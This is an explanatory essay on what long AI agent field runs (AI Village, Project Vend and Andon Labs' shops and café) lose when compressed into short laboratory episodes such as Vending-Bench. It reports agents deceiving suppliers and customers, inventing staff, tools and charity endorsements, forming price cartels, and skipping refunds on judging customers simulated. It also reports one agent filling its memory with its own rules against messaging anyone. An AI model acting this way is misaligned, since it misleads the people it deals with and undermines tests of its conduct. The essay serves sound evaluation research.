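# What weeks-long AI agent field runs lose when compressed into short laboratory episodes

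## Field runs, laboratory episodes and the step between them

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop, using tools such as a browser, email or a terminal to pursue a goal. In a field run, an agent operates for days to months in an open setting that the researchers do not fully control. It may keep a shop, raise money for charity or write to strangers. In a laboratory episode, an agent works through a repeatable scenario, usually minutes to hours long, whose contents the researchers set. Agents in field runs behave in ways that nobody planned for, some of them worrying. Researchers who want to study such behaviour closely usually try to reproduce it in a laboratory episode, but the short version tends to leave out much of the agent's context, including its notes, its weeks of history and the people it dealt with. It is then hard to know whether the behaviour still appears without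 that context, and whether it appears for the same reason.

### How an agent works for weeks

A language model takes in text, and often images, and puts out text. A scaffold, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory, turns it into an agent. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes a typical loop. The scaffold sends the model a prompt describing its situation and the tools it can use. The model replies with a single action, such as clicking at certain coordinates or posting a message. A server carries out the action on the agent's computer, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model in a new prompt, and the model picks its next action.

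On its own, this loop would run into trouble within hours, because every click and message lengthens the record and the model's context window, the text it can take in at one time, is limited. The scaffold that Binksmith describes gets round this by having the agent keep notes. Every 40 actions, it encourages the agent to write down anything it may need later, adds the new entry to the earlier ones and starts a fresh session with the updated notes in the prompt. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to shorten them. An agent's persistent memory is text like this, which is kept when the context window is cleared and put back into the prompt later.

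The model stays the same during a run. What an agent learned in its second week can reach it in its tenth only as text, in its notes, in files or in something another party wrote, and the notes lose information. Binksmith mentions agents that stop recording that they have a Twitter account and never tweet again. The agents can search the history of past days, but they have to suspect that something is missing before they do. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes a less visible loss, in which repeated summaries keep an agent's conclusions but drop its doubts about them, so that a later session takes a guess as a settled fact. This is one cause of drift, a gradual change in an agent's goals, beliefs or conduct over a run without a change to the model.

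### The AI Village

The usual example of a field run is the AI Village, which the British non-profit AI Digest has operated since April 2025. It began with four models running for two hours each weekday. Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?* lists them as GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to AI Digest's timeline, the daily run was extended to three hours in July 2025 and four in October. Binksmith counted over 15 agents in June 2026, and Kozobarich counts 27, running for eight hours a day.

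Each agent in the AI Village has its own Linux computer, internet access, an email account and a place in a shared group chat. The staff set a new goal every one to four weeks. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports 16 goals over the first nine months, each taking between 20 and 80 hours and ranging from selling merchandise to running an experiment on human subjects. The agents' notes carry over from one goal to the next, so the agents have to update them when the goal changes. The kickoff message in AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026), for example, suggests recording in memory that the previous goal is done.

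Human involvement has varied. In the early months any viewer could write in the group chat, and some visitors helped the agents while others trolled them. The staff later closed the chat to outsiders, and by mid-2026 they sent perhaps one to four steering messages a week. They also require agents to ask permission before contacting strangers, because they had seen agents overestimate how welcome their messages would be.

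With rare exceptions, each model has one persistent instance in the Village, with one set of notes, so Tekofsky calls the findings existence proofs rather than controlled measurements. They show that an agent can do something, but not how often other copies of the same model would do it, or whether the behavior is a trait of the model or an accident of one agent's history. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro came to treat its own misclicks as system bugs, Tekofsky could not tell whether a fresh copy would have done the same. The closest thing to a second copy was another instance of Claude Opus 4.5, which ran for four months in a different scaffold. Binksmith noticed no major difference in competence between the two instances, but because their scaffolds differed, the comparison was more a check on the scaffold than a repeat of the run.

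Other limits come from the setting. The agents influence one another, so something one agent made up can occupy the whole group for hours. Much of the work goes through a graphical interface, which the models of early 2025 handled badly, and a scaffold built for a particular task might reveal skills that the general one hides. AI Digest also keeps changing prompts and tools. The documentation for its *AI Village dataset* therefore includes a dated log of these changes, so that researchers do not mistake the effect of a new prompt for a new disposition. It also advises them to check an agent's account of events against the screenshots.

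### Why researchers translate field observations

Showing that a behaviour can occur is enough to raise an alarm, but choosing a remedy also requires some idea of how often the behaviour occurs, in which models, and what causes it.

Field runs are badly suited to answering any of these questions. AI Digest's agents raised $1,984 for charity in the spring of 2025. A year later, newer and more capable models took on the same kind of goal and raised $510. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop mainly to weaker interest among human followers, who could no longer join the chat and for whom an AI fundraiser had lost some of its novelty. That explanation may well be right, but the models, the chat rules and the public mood had all changed between the two runs, and nobody can repeat the 2025 run with only one of them changed.

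Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) generalise the point in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They use "open-world evaluation" for long, messy, real-world tasks that researchers run only a few times and assess mainly by reading the logs. The group, which includes a member of AI Digest, defends the method as an early warning of what agents can do. It also concedes that two runs of one agent can differ more than two agents do, that the internet changes between runs, and that readers may miss behaviour in a log of hundreds of millions of tokens. These problems are tolerable when testing whether an agent can publish an app, since one success is enough to show that it can, but they matter more when estimating how likely an agent is to deceive a stranger.

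Laboratory episodes allow controlled comparisons that field runs don't. Researchers can run an episode 500 times with a certain sentence in the agent's notes and 500 times without it, keep everything else fixed, and attribute the difference in results to that sentence. They can also test ten models on the same scenario. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) distinguish on similar grounds between deployment evaluations, which measure whether a complete system succeeds under realistic conditions, and diagnostic evaluations, which use controlled contrasts to find out why it fails. In their view, neither can replace the other.

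*Emergence World* (2026), a paper on a simulated society of agents that runs for weeks, makes the stronger claim in its conclusion that agent intelligence over long horizons is a different construct from agent intelligence on short tasks, and that the same methods cannot measure both. If that were strictly true, there would be no hope of translating field runs into short laboratory episodes. The position of Peng and colleagues is easier to work with because it replaces a general doubt with a specific check of which conditions the short test and the long run share.

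### What a short episode samples

A little probability makes the problem exact. Let B be the behaviour of interest, say, an agent telling a stranger that a charity uses its software when no charity does. Let *s* be the agent's state at a given moment: its notes, the recent history in its context window and the files it has left on its computer. Let *x* be the situation it faces, such as having to write to a new charity. The rate of B in the field, per occasion of that kind, is

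$$P_{\text{field}}(B) = \sum_{s} P(B \mid s, x)\, P_{\text{field}}(s)$$

The overall chance of B is the sum, over all states, of the chance that B occurs in a state times the share of occasions on which the agent is in that state. The same equation applies to a laboratory episode, but with different shares, P_lab(*s*). Often the blank state in which a new agent starts has a share of 100%.

Suppose there are only two states. The numbers here are invented.

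| Agent's state | Share of field occasions | Chance of B in that state | Contribution to field rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes contain nothing false about charities | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Notes wrongly list a charity as a user | 5% | 40% | 2% |

The field rate is 2%, or about 20 false claims in 1,000 letters. A laboratory then tests the same model, always with blank notes, and the expected number of false claims is zero whether it runs 100 episodes or 10,000. If 10,000 episodes produce no false claims, the usual statistical conclusion is that the true rate is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. That bound is sound for an agent with blank notes, but as an estimate of the field rate it is too low by a factor of more than sixty, and running more episodes would only move it further from the field rate.

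It is more realistic to assume that the agent sometimes invents a charity unprompted, so that the chance of B with clean notes is 0.2% instead of zero. The field rate then rises slightly, to 2.19%, and 10,000 blank episodes produce about 20 false claims. The laboratory rate is still only about one-eleventh of the field rate. All 20 laboratory cases are also spontaneous inventions, whereas about 91% of the field cases come from a bad note. A researcher who read those 20 transcripts closely would therefore be studying a minor cause of the behaviour in the field.

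The obvious repair is a seeded history, which is a set of past messages, actions or notes that researchers place in an episode so that it starts in the middle of a run. If half of the episodes begin with the false note, the table's figures imply that B will occur in 20% of all episodes, ten times the field rate. Researchers can recover the field rate by reporting the rate for each state separately and weighting it by how often that state occurs in the field, since 40% of 5% is 2%. But this correction works only if the laboratory has sampled every state that matters and the researchers know the field weights, such as the 5% for the false note. Those weights are hard to estimate from the Village because it has only one instance of each model. Its logs record how often one agent was in a given state along one path, and another copy of the model might have written the false note on its third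 day or never.

Evidence from software engineering suggests that the starting state can matter a great deal. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same code. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs on average when they started each one from a correct version of the code, and 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures later in the series, 318 were on bugs that the same systems could fix when they started from correct code. These results concern competence and inherited code rather than misconduct and inherited notes, so they support the general form of the argument but not any particular number. Peng and colleagues add that clearing the context, repairing the agent's earlier work and revealing the next goal are separate interventions, each of which defines a different quantity. A description of an experiment is therefore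 incomplete if it says only that the agent was reset.

### When a behaviour survives translation

A field behaviour survives translation if it reappears in the laboratory, which researchers can test in three ways. The occurrence test checks whether the behaviour appears at all. The rate test checks whether it appears about as often as in the field, after researchers have counted the same kind of occasion in both places and weighted the states accordingly. The cause test checks whether it appears for the same reason, which requires both that removing the suspected cause in the laboratory stops the behaviour and that the field record shows that cause at work.

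A behaviour can pass one test and fail another. If a scenario's instructions press the agent to win support by any means, the agent might well make false claims about charities, and the behaviour would pass the test of occurrence. But if the false claims in the field came from a corrupted note, softening the instructions would stop them only in the laboratory. Conversely, an artificially high rate does little harm when the purpose is to identify a cause, since a laboratory may deliberately make a rare state common to study it.

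Testing what caused an action depends on good field records. AI Digest offers its dataset of about 1.14 million computer-use turns and 165,000 memory entries partly for building evaluations from real situations. Researchers can find a troubling action in it and look up what the agent had noted beforehand. The release leaves out the raw call logs, which contain the exact prompts, so a reconstruction from the public files is approximate.

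Five features of field runs are the most likely to be lost in laboratory episodes. Accumulated notes and long running time mainly affect *s*, because they determine which states an agent reaches and how often. The other three belong mainly to *x*: counterparties (people, companies or other agents that deal with the agent and have aims of their own), real money with lasting consequences, and an audience that responds. Replacing a customer with a script may change P(B | *s*, *x*) itself, which reweighting the states cannot correct. These three features also leave traces in the agent's notes, so a counterparty's lie in one week can be part of the agent's state in the next.

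Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small office shop, combined all five. Removing any of them may also affect evaluation awareness, a model's belief that it is being tested. This belief is part of *s*, and it may be more common in the laboratory than in the field even when the notes are identical.

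## The same vending business in an office and in a simulation

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, has had language models run the same small business in a simulation and in offices. A run of the simulated vending machine, Vending-Bench, takes a few hours. In Project Vend and its successors, agents stock real office fridges and deal for weeks or months with people who want snacks and discounts and sometimes make fun of the agent. Few field runs have such a close laboratory counterpart. Andon Labs published the simulation in February 2025, and the office shop was running by the end of March. The simulation is therefore more like a forecast that the shop then tested, and cannot be a replication of anything that went wrong in the office.

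### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. According to its prompt, the agent, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, owned a vending machine, should make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, set prices, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack. Andon Labs staff did the physical work for an hourly fee.

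Part of this field run was staged. The agent's email tool could not reach the outside world, and Andon Labs played the wholesalers without telling the agent. The customers were real, but most were Anthropic employees, who tried to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could talk to it.

The shop lost money, much of it because the agent was too eager to please customers. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke and others made similar requests, the agent bought a large batch of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. This caused the steepest fall in the shop's net worth. The agent also gave discount codes to people who pleaded for them and gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, the agent agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them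 again within days. It also missed a chance to profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. The agent only promised to keep the request in mind.

The oddest episode began on 31 March 2025, when the agent mentioned a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, who did not exist. After a real Andon Labs employee corrected it, the agent threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, the agent tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Then it realized that the date was 1 April. Its notes recorded a fictitious meeting with security, where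 it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave staff this explanation and went back to work.

Anthropic does not know what caused this. It notes that the setup misled the agent in some ways, such as by describing its Slack messages as email. One such episode in one shop is not enough to tell whether that contributed.

### What changed in the second phase

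Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, continues the account with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent now had a customer database, a web browser, an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and counts this among the most effective changes. The business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

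Anthropic also gave the agent a chief executive, a second agent named Seymour Cash, to impose some financial discipline. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash also approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Cash. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, and on some nights they stopped discussing business and exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours, which Anthropic eventually curbed with firmer prompts.

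It is hard to say which change helped most, because Anthropic altered the models, tools and prompts throughout, with no clear boundary between the phases. The customers changed too. Staff were by then tiring of asking for deals, so the agent may have given fewer discounts because it had become firmer or because fewer people were pressing it.

Staff also kept finding other ways to trick the agents. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them about a 1958 US law that forbids onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a job as a guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the CEO agent's name, staff persuaded Claudius that one of them, Mihir, had been elected the actual chief executive, and the project's overseers had to step in. Anthropic then let reporters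 at the *Wall Street Journal* try the setup. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the newsroom's agent ordered a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined its business.

### Other office machines

Between the two reports, Andon Labs placed machines in other offices. Its *Safety Report* (2025), published in August, covers seven machines, six language models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened.

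The worst losses on paper came when one agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, devised a Happy Hour and sold $50 store credits for $1 each. A customer bought 1,000 of them, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 bill with the credit itself, a loss of $49,000. During the same promotion, the agent agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After a customer questioned whether the shop could afford this, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled the orders.

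Agents on other models invented things. One running on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled Amazon shopping carts, and when an Andon Labs founder challenged it, it gave a name and input fields for the tool. Another, on the small open model gpt-oss-20b, made up a four-person pricing team with names and job titles, and later a safety inspection report. Andon Labs finds that in nearly all the deception it saw, an agent fabricated something to satisfy the person asking. Such deception is difficult to tell apart from a mistake, but in the pricing team case, the model's reasoning shows that it noted it had no names and then chose some.

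The report also describes a tendency to escalate. When Andon Labs was slow to handle some refunds, a CEO agent wrote in capital letters throughout its reasoning and notes about a "nuclear" payment apocalypse. Andon Labs has the impression that such language grows over time as agents read their own output and one another's. In extreme cases, they stop using their tools effectively.

Human checks kept some of these failures from doing much damage. Pranksters copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and talked an agent into selling MacBooks for $5 each, but a person had to approve every purchase and no order went through. People in these offices typically tried to trick each machine several times a day. This is useful for finding weaknesses, but Andon Labs concedes that it makes the test somewhat less realistic. The share of customers with bad intentions in these offices is therefore a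 poor guide to the share an ordinary shop would face.

### How the simulated machine works

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives each agent $500 and a simulated machine with twelve slots, and charges it $2 a day. The simulated clock moves when the agent acts, by 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or five hours depending on the tool. The agent can also skip to the next morning, when it learns what it has sold and whether it has mail. A second agent stands in for the humans who would stock the machine and collect the cash.

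To buy stock, the agent looks up wholesalers with a real search engine and emails them. If the address belongs to a real company, the software gathers information about it and has GPT-4o write a reply, which arrives the next simulated day. To place an order, the agent has to state the products, quantities, delivery address and account to charge. The goods arrive a few days later.

Demand comes from a formula. GPT-4o sets three numbers for each product: a reference price *p₀*, a base level of daily sales *b* and a price elasticity *ε*, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Backlund and Petersson describe the rest in words. On the simplest reading, the number of units sold in a day at price *p* is roughly

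$$q \approx b\left(1+\varepsilon\,\frac{p-p_0}{p_0}\right)\times d\times m\times w\times v$$

where *d*, *m* and *w* adjust for the weekday, the month and the weather, and *v* rewards a good variety of products and penalises too many. The software then adds random noise, rounds the result and makes sure that sales do not exceed the stock in the machine.

In an invented example, a bag of crisps has a reference price of $2, base sales of 8 a day and an elasticity of −1.5. If the agent charges $2.50, 25% above the reference price, sales fall by 37.5% to 5 bags a day, and daily revenue drops from $16 to $12.50. An agent can learn this relationship from its sales figures, and in its best runs Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected that sales rose at weekends. The simulated customers cannot send the agent a message.

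A Vending-Bench run lasts up to 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs use about 25 million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and take five to ten hours, which is long for a laboratory test. The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history but can store notes without limit. The benchmark keeps two of the five features of field runs in compressed form, the accumulated notes and the passage of time, but it replaces the people with generated text and a formula, and the money with a number.

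Backlund and Petersson ran each of nine models five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average final net worth at $2,218, ahead of o3-mini with $907 and GPT-4o with $335. One person who played for five hours finished with $844. Results varied widely between runs. Sonnet's worst result was $476, and at least one of its five runs sold nothing. In separate tests with GPT-4o mini, removing the daily fee did not raise sales, because without that pressure the model tended to keep skipping to the next day.

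### How simulated runs fall apart

Many of the breakdowns started with a small misunderstanding. A supplier confirms an order and gives a delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumes the goods have arrived, tells its helper to stock them and gets an error, because the delivery comes later in the day. A person would wait a few hours, but the agents often concluded that something had gone badly wrong and tried to fix it.

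In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched for emergency contacts, declared its business closed and then noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account. It reported the fee to the FBI as a financial crime. Whenever it failed to use a tool, an automatic message told it to continue its mission. It first replied that the business was dead, then that the laws of physics ruled out continuing, and eventually gave no answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent daily threats, with deadlines shrinking from thirty days to one second. For about 1,300 messages, an o3-mini agent typed the names of its tools instead of calling them. Recovery was rare, but one Gemini 2.0 Flash agent that had given up for hundreds of messages reread an old email, found that its goods had arrived and made some sales.

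Backlund and Petersson checked whether the collapse came when the agent's history reached its 30,000-token limit and the oldest messages began to drop out.

| Model | Average day sales stopped | Average day memory filled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |

Across all nine models the correlation between the two dates is only 0.167, and Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input length cannot be the whole explanation. The correlation is weak support for this, because their figures give about 0.81 when Gemini 2.0 Pro is left out. But a high correlation would not show that full memory causes the collapse either, since a model that does little each simulated day will tend to reach both dates late.

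The gaps between the dates are better evidence. Haiku stopped selling more than three weeks before its memory would typically fill, and Sonnet kept selling for about seven weeks after its own typically would have. A full memory is therefore not necessary for a breakdown and does not immediately trigger one. Forgetting may still have contributed in the later cases, because once the memory is full the agent loses older messages every day. But GPT-4o mini did worse with a 60,000-token window than with a 10,000-token one. Misreading the delivery date does not require a long history, so a short episode that starts on the morning a delivery is due could test for it.

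### Vending-Bench 2 and the conduct of newer models

In November 2025, Andon Labs replaced the test with Vending-Bench 2, which drew on the company's experience with real vending machines. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the new version adds suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. Every run now covers a simulated year, and the score is the final account balance, averaged over five runs.

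In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds six runs for each of three newer models, which averaged $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, roughly four times what the best model earned.

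As the models became competent, Andon Labs paid more attention to how they made their money. Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged just over $8,000, also formed a price cartel in a version of the test where several agents compete at one location, according to Futurism. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that its successor behaved better but earned less, and still joined cartels, though less often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published two weeks later, reports a partial return to the earlier behavior. Claude Fable 5 told a supplier about a cheaper rival quote that did not exist and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a difference at least that large would arise about one time in ten even if both models were equally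 likely to form cartels.

None of the three models Andon Labs tested in September colluded, but all of them deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy not to mention duplicate shipments. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* lists similar conduct by Opus 5, which made up supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that called for refunds. TechFeed, summarising the same coverage, notes that only days earlier Anthropic had reported an unusually low rate of deception for Opus 5, based on its own audits. Both results can be right, because an audit and a year of simulated trading put a model in different situations, and a model that rarely lies elsewhere may lie to get a better price from a supplier.

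Some models recognised that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a customer's refund because the customers were simulated. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, describes a later version, Fable 5.2, that remembered the benchmark's paper, ordered cautiously and finished twelfth.

### The two settings side by side

The office column in the table below draws on both phases of Project Vend and on Andon Labs' other office machines. The simulation column draws on both versions of Vending-Bench and on the competitive variant.

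| Failure | Office | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| **In both** | | |
| Prices set too low | Metal cubes sold below cost | GPT-4o mini outsold the human but earned less |
| Alarm out of proportion to the problem | Emails to security; a "nuclear" payment crisis | A report to the FBI; one-second legal deadlines |
| False statements to others | Invented staff, tools and documents, mostly to satisfy customers | Invented quotes and price histories, to get better terms |
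| **Only in the office** | | |
| Discounts and gifts for those who ask | Frequent, and resumed after the agent had promised to stop | Not reported |
| Belief in false claims of identity or authority | A copied Slack profile; an imposter CEO | Not reported |
| Claim to be physically present | The blazer and tie | Not reported |
| **Only in the simulation** | | |
| Closing the business after misreading a delivery date | Not reported | Repeated across models |
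| Price cartels | Not reported | Several Claude models |
| Ignoring refunds that are due | Not reported; Cash was too generous with them | Opus 5 |

Discounts are the clearest case of something the original simulation could not have predicted. They cost the office shop a good deal of money, but Vending-Bench used a formula in place of customers, so nobody could ask for one. Vending-Bench 2 narrows the gap a little by adding customers who ask for refunds, but their demands are scripted, unlike those of colleagues who spend months looking for the agent's weak spots.

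The office shop also has no competing agent to form a cartel with, and its agent has fewer chances to cheat suppliers because the wholesalers are Andon Labs staff in disguise. The absence of cartels in the office is therefore no evidence that agents in real markets would avoid them.

The blazer episode is harder to classify. In the office, the people waiting for drinks found the agent's promise to deliver them in person absurd. Their objections exposed its confusion and seem to have made it worse for a time. In the simulation, Haiku signed its threats as John Johnson, presumably the name in its instructions, and the supplier had no reason to object. An agent with the same confusion might go unnoticed there.

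Alarm is the best candidate for a behaviour that occurs in both settings, and both agents even used the word "nuclear", Haiku in its threats. But the causes look different. Haiku's crisis came from its own mistake, since the supplier had delivered the goods, whereas the office CEO agent faced a real delay by real people. Andon Labs suspects that reading one's own dramatic messages encourages more of them, and if so, the two agents' alarm may share a deeper cause. Rerunning both episodes with the earlier messages rewritten in neutral language would test this.

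How long a failure lasts also depends on whether people respond to it. Sonnet's collapse in the simulation went on for hundreds of messages with no reply except the automatic instruction to continue. In the office, customers and staff corrected the agents, and Andon Labs found that a reminder about profits could get an agent back on track. The total shutdowns in the simulation may therefore show what would happen in a field run if people stopped answering.

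Several other differences prevent a direct comparison of rates. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which ran the first shop, is not among the nine models in the Vending-Bench paper, and the models that Andon Labs found forming cartels came out about a year later. The shop's agent was told to make a profit with popular products, while the agents in Vending-Bench 2 have to make as much money as they can in a year. The tools also differed, and Anthropic kept changing them. Any of these differences could explain a contrast such as generous refunds in the office and withheld refunds in the simulation, and the newer models' willingness to cheat may have more to do with their training than with their surroundings. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) links the weaker scores of Opus 4.8 to Anthropic's decision to drop some training in business skills.

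Apparent progress also depends on the setting. Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after six months the office machine was doing so well that it had become a little boring, and that he now doubts humans could do much better. In the simulation, his company estimates that a human could earn four times as much as the best model. These views need not conflict, since his remark is an impression and the $63,000 is a calculation. But the difference between good and excellent managers may also stop showing sooner in an office with modest demand than in a simulated year of hard bargaining.

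### A store and a café

Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of larger premises. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Andon Market, where an agent named Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers while human attendants serve customers and fill the shelves. In Stockholm, an agent named Mona, initially powered by Google's Gemini, has run a café since April 2026. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported early sales of more than $5,700 and less than $5,000 of the original budget left.

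Some of the café's mistakes have no parallel in either version of the vending business. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the baristas pointed this out, it suggested using the high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the results of such orders on a shelf labelled "Hall of Shame". A simulated vending machine has no kitchen where an order could prove useless and no baristas to respond to it.

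The café also offers a rough test of how much the model matters when the business stays the same. Gemini agreed to a customer's request for a 99% discount, much as Claude had given in to Anthropic's staff a year earlier, and partly for this reason Andon Labs replaced it with GPT-5.5. The new agent was much harder to persuade. It turned down an influencer who offered to promote the café to 17,000 followers in return for something free, an offer Petersson thought might have been worth accepting. The discount problem therefore seems to depend at least partly on the model, not only on whether customers ask. The café's finances also looked better after the change, but Petersson is more cautious about that comparison because Gemini had to handle the burst of publicity around the opening and GPT-5.5 did not.

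The new manager made a subtler error when Andon Labs asked it to justify the café's opening hours. It concluded from past sales that the current hours were the best possible because the café had never sold anything outside them, overlooking that the café had never been open at other times.

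## Accumulated memory and notes

The café manager made the mistake about opening hours because they read a record without asking how it had been produced. An agent with persistent memory can make the same kind of mistake whenever a new session reads notes from an earlier one. A laboratory episode that starts with blank notes removes this risk, along with any behaviour that depends on it.

### How an event becomes an inherited fact

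When an agent tries something and sees the result, it has both in its context window and can compare them. Kozobarich finds that agents in the AI Village often catch their own errors at this stage by checking their action logs when the screen does not match what they thought they had done. The notes an agent passes to its next session mostly omit the failed attempts and the reasons for doubt. After a few rounds of summarising, the notes may contain only a line such as "I verified before reporting", with no record of what the agent verified or how. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the Village's agents, said, "Tomorrow, I will read my own memory and I will believe it." The next session acts on the summarised claim and adds the results to the notes.

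Kozobarich follows one such note. While working on a goal to reduce global poverty, the agents built a web page that checked whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. One charity, Heifer International, sent a polite and probably automatic rejection. The agents recorded it as "social proof" that their tool was useful, and then noted that all future outreach should mention it. By the end of the campaign they were telling strangers that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million people and had cut manual screening time by 90%. No single session had to invent all of this, because an agent writing a persuasive letter could start from the "social proof" in its notes and add only a little.

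An agent's notes can also omit corrections. In a Village game with hidden saboteurs, the other agents voted out the one running in Claude Code after it had a technical failure. The next day the staff confirmed that the failure had been real, but one agent still wrote in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". An agent that read this note in a later session would distrust Claude Code even though the staff had cleared it.

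Notes can also push an agent towards caution. In *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* (2026), the Village's team compares its agents with the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face. The team describes a GPT-5.6 model that was assigned an outreach goal but filled its memory with its own rules against messaging anyone.

A small calculation shows why careful reasoning in the later session is no protection. Suppose an agent starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that its computer is faulty, which means odds of 1 to 9. Its clicks often fail, but it aims so badly that they would fail about as often on a sound computer. The failures are therefore no evidence either way, and the odds should stay at 1 to 9 however many there are. Now suppose that earlier sessions recorded three of these failures as bugs, and that a genuine bug is four times as likely to turn up on a faulty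 computer as on a sound one. A session that takes the notes at face value, and counts each bug as separate evidence, will arrive at

$$\text{odds} = \frac{1}{9}\times 4^{3} = \frac{64}{9}\approx 7.1$$

or a probability of about 88%. The numbers are invented, and language models do not explicitly calculate like this. But the example locates the error. The later session reasons correctly from what it has, and the mistake happened earlier, when a session wrote "bug" after seeing only a failed click. The belief then feeds itself, since an agent that is 88% sure of a fault will be quicker to record the next failed click as a fourth bug.

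### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the hostile computer

Something similar happened to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that joined the Village in April 2025. In that year's merchandise contest, it spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept missing the buttons. Tekofsky reports that it logged the failures as interface errors, and that the log led it to expect the next misclick to be a system bug too. It became convinced that it was trapped and published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". According to AI Village's *Saving Gemini* (2026), the staff fixed its computer and talked with it until it felt better. The repair suggests that some of its complaints were justified.

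The agent kept expecting bugs even after this help. Kozobarich and Horwitz describe its next months as outside observers in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* (2026), an account they call far from rigorous. Gemini led the group through a week of debugging in which they documented 26 supposed bugs. It gave its troubles names such as "the Paperclip-Labyrinth", which probably helped them to last, since a summary can keep a name while dropping the description of what happened on the screen.

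In December 2025 Binksmith, who directs the Village, told the agents that their problems were mainly user error. Gemini accepted this and recorded it in its memory as "The Great Misinterpretation", adding that the failures it had named were constructs that came from its own mistakes. But Kozobarich and Horwitz describe the same pattern in a chess tournament, where Gemini reported "game-breaking bugs" to the help desk on the last day. When the staff suggested that it do its best with workarounds, Gemini accused them of not taking the report seriously and withdrew.

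By June 2026 Gemini was blaming an intelligent adversary working through the system, and it wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" that claimed "irrefutable proof" of one. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), which was written by a language model and may contain errors, counts 58 reports of hostile attacks in a week when Gemini was supposed to be playing a text adventure.

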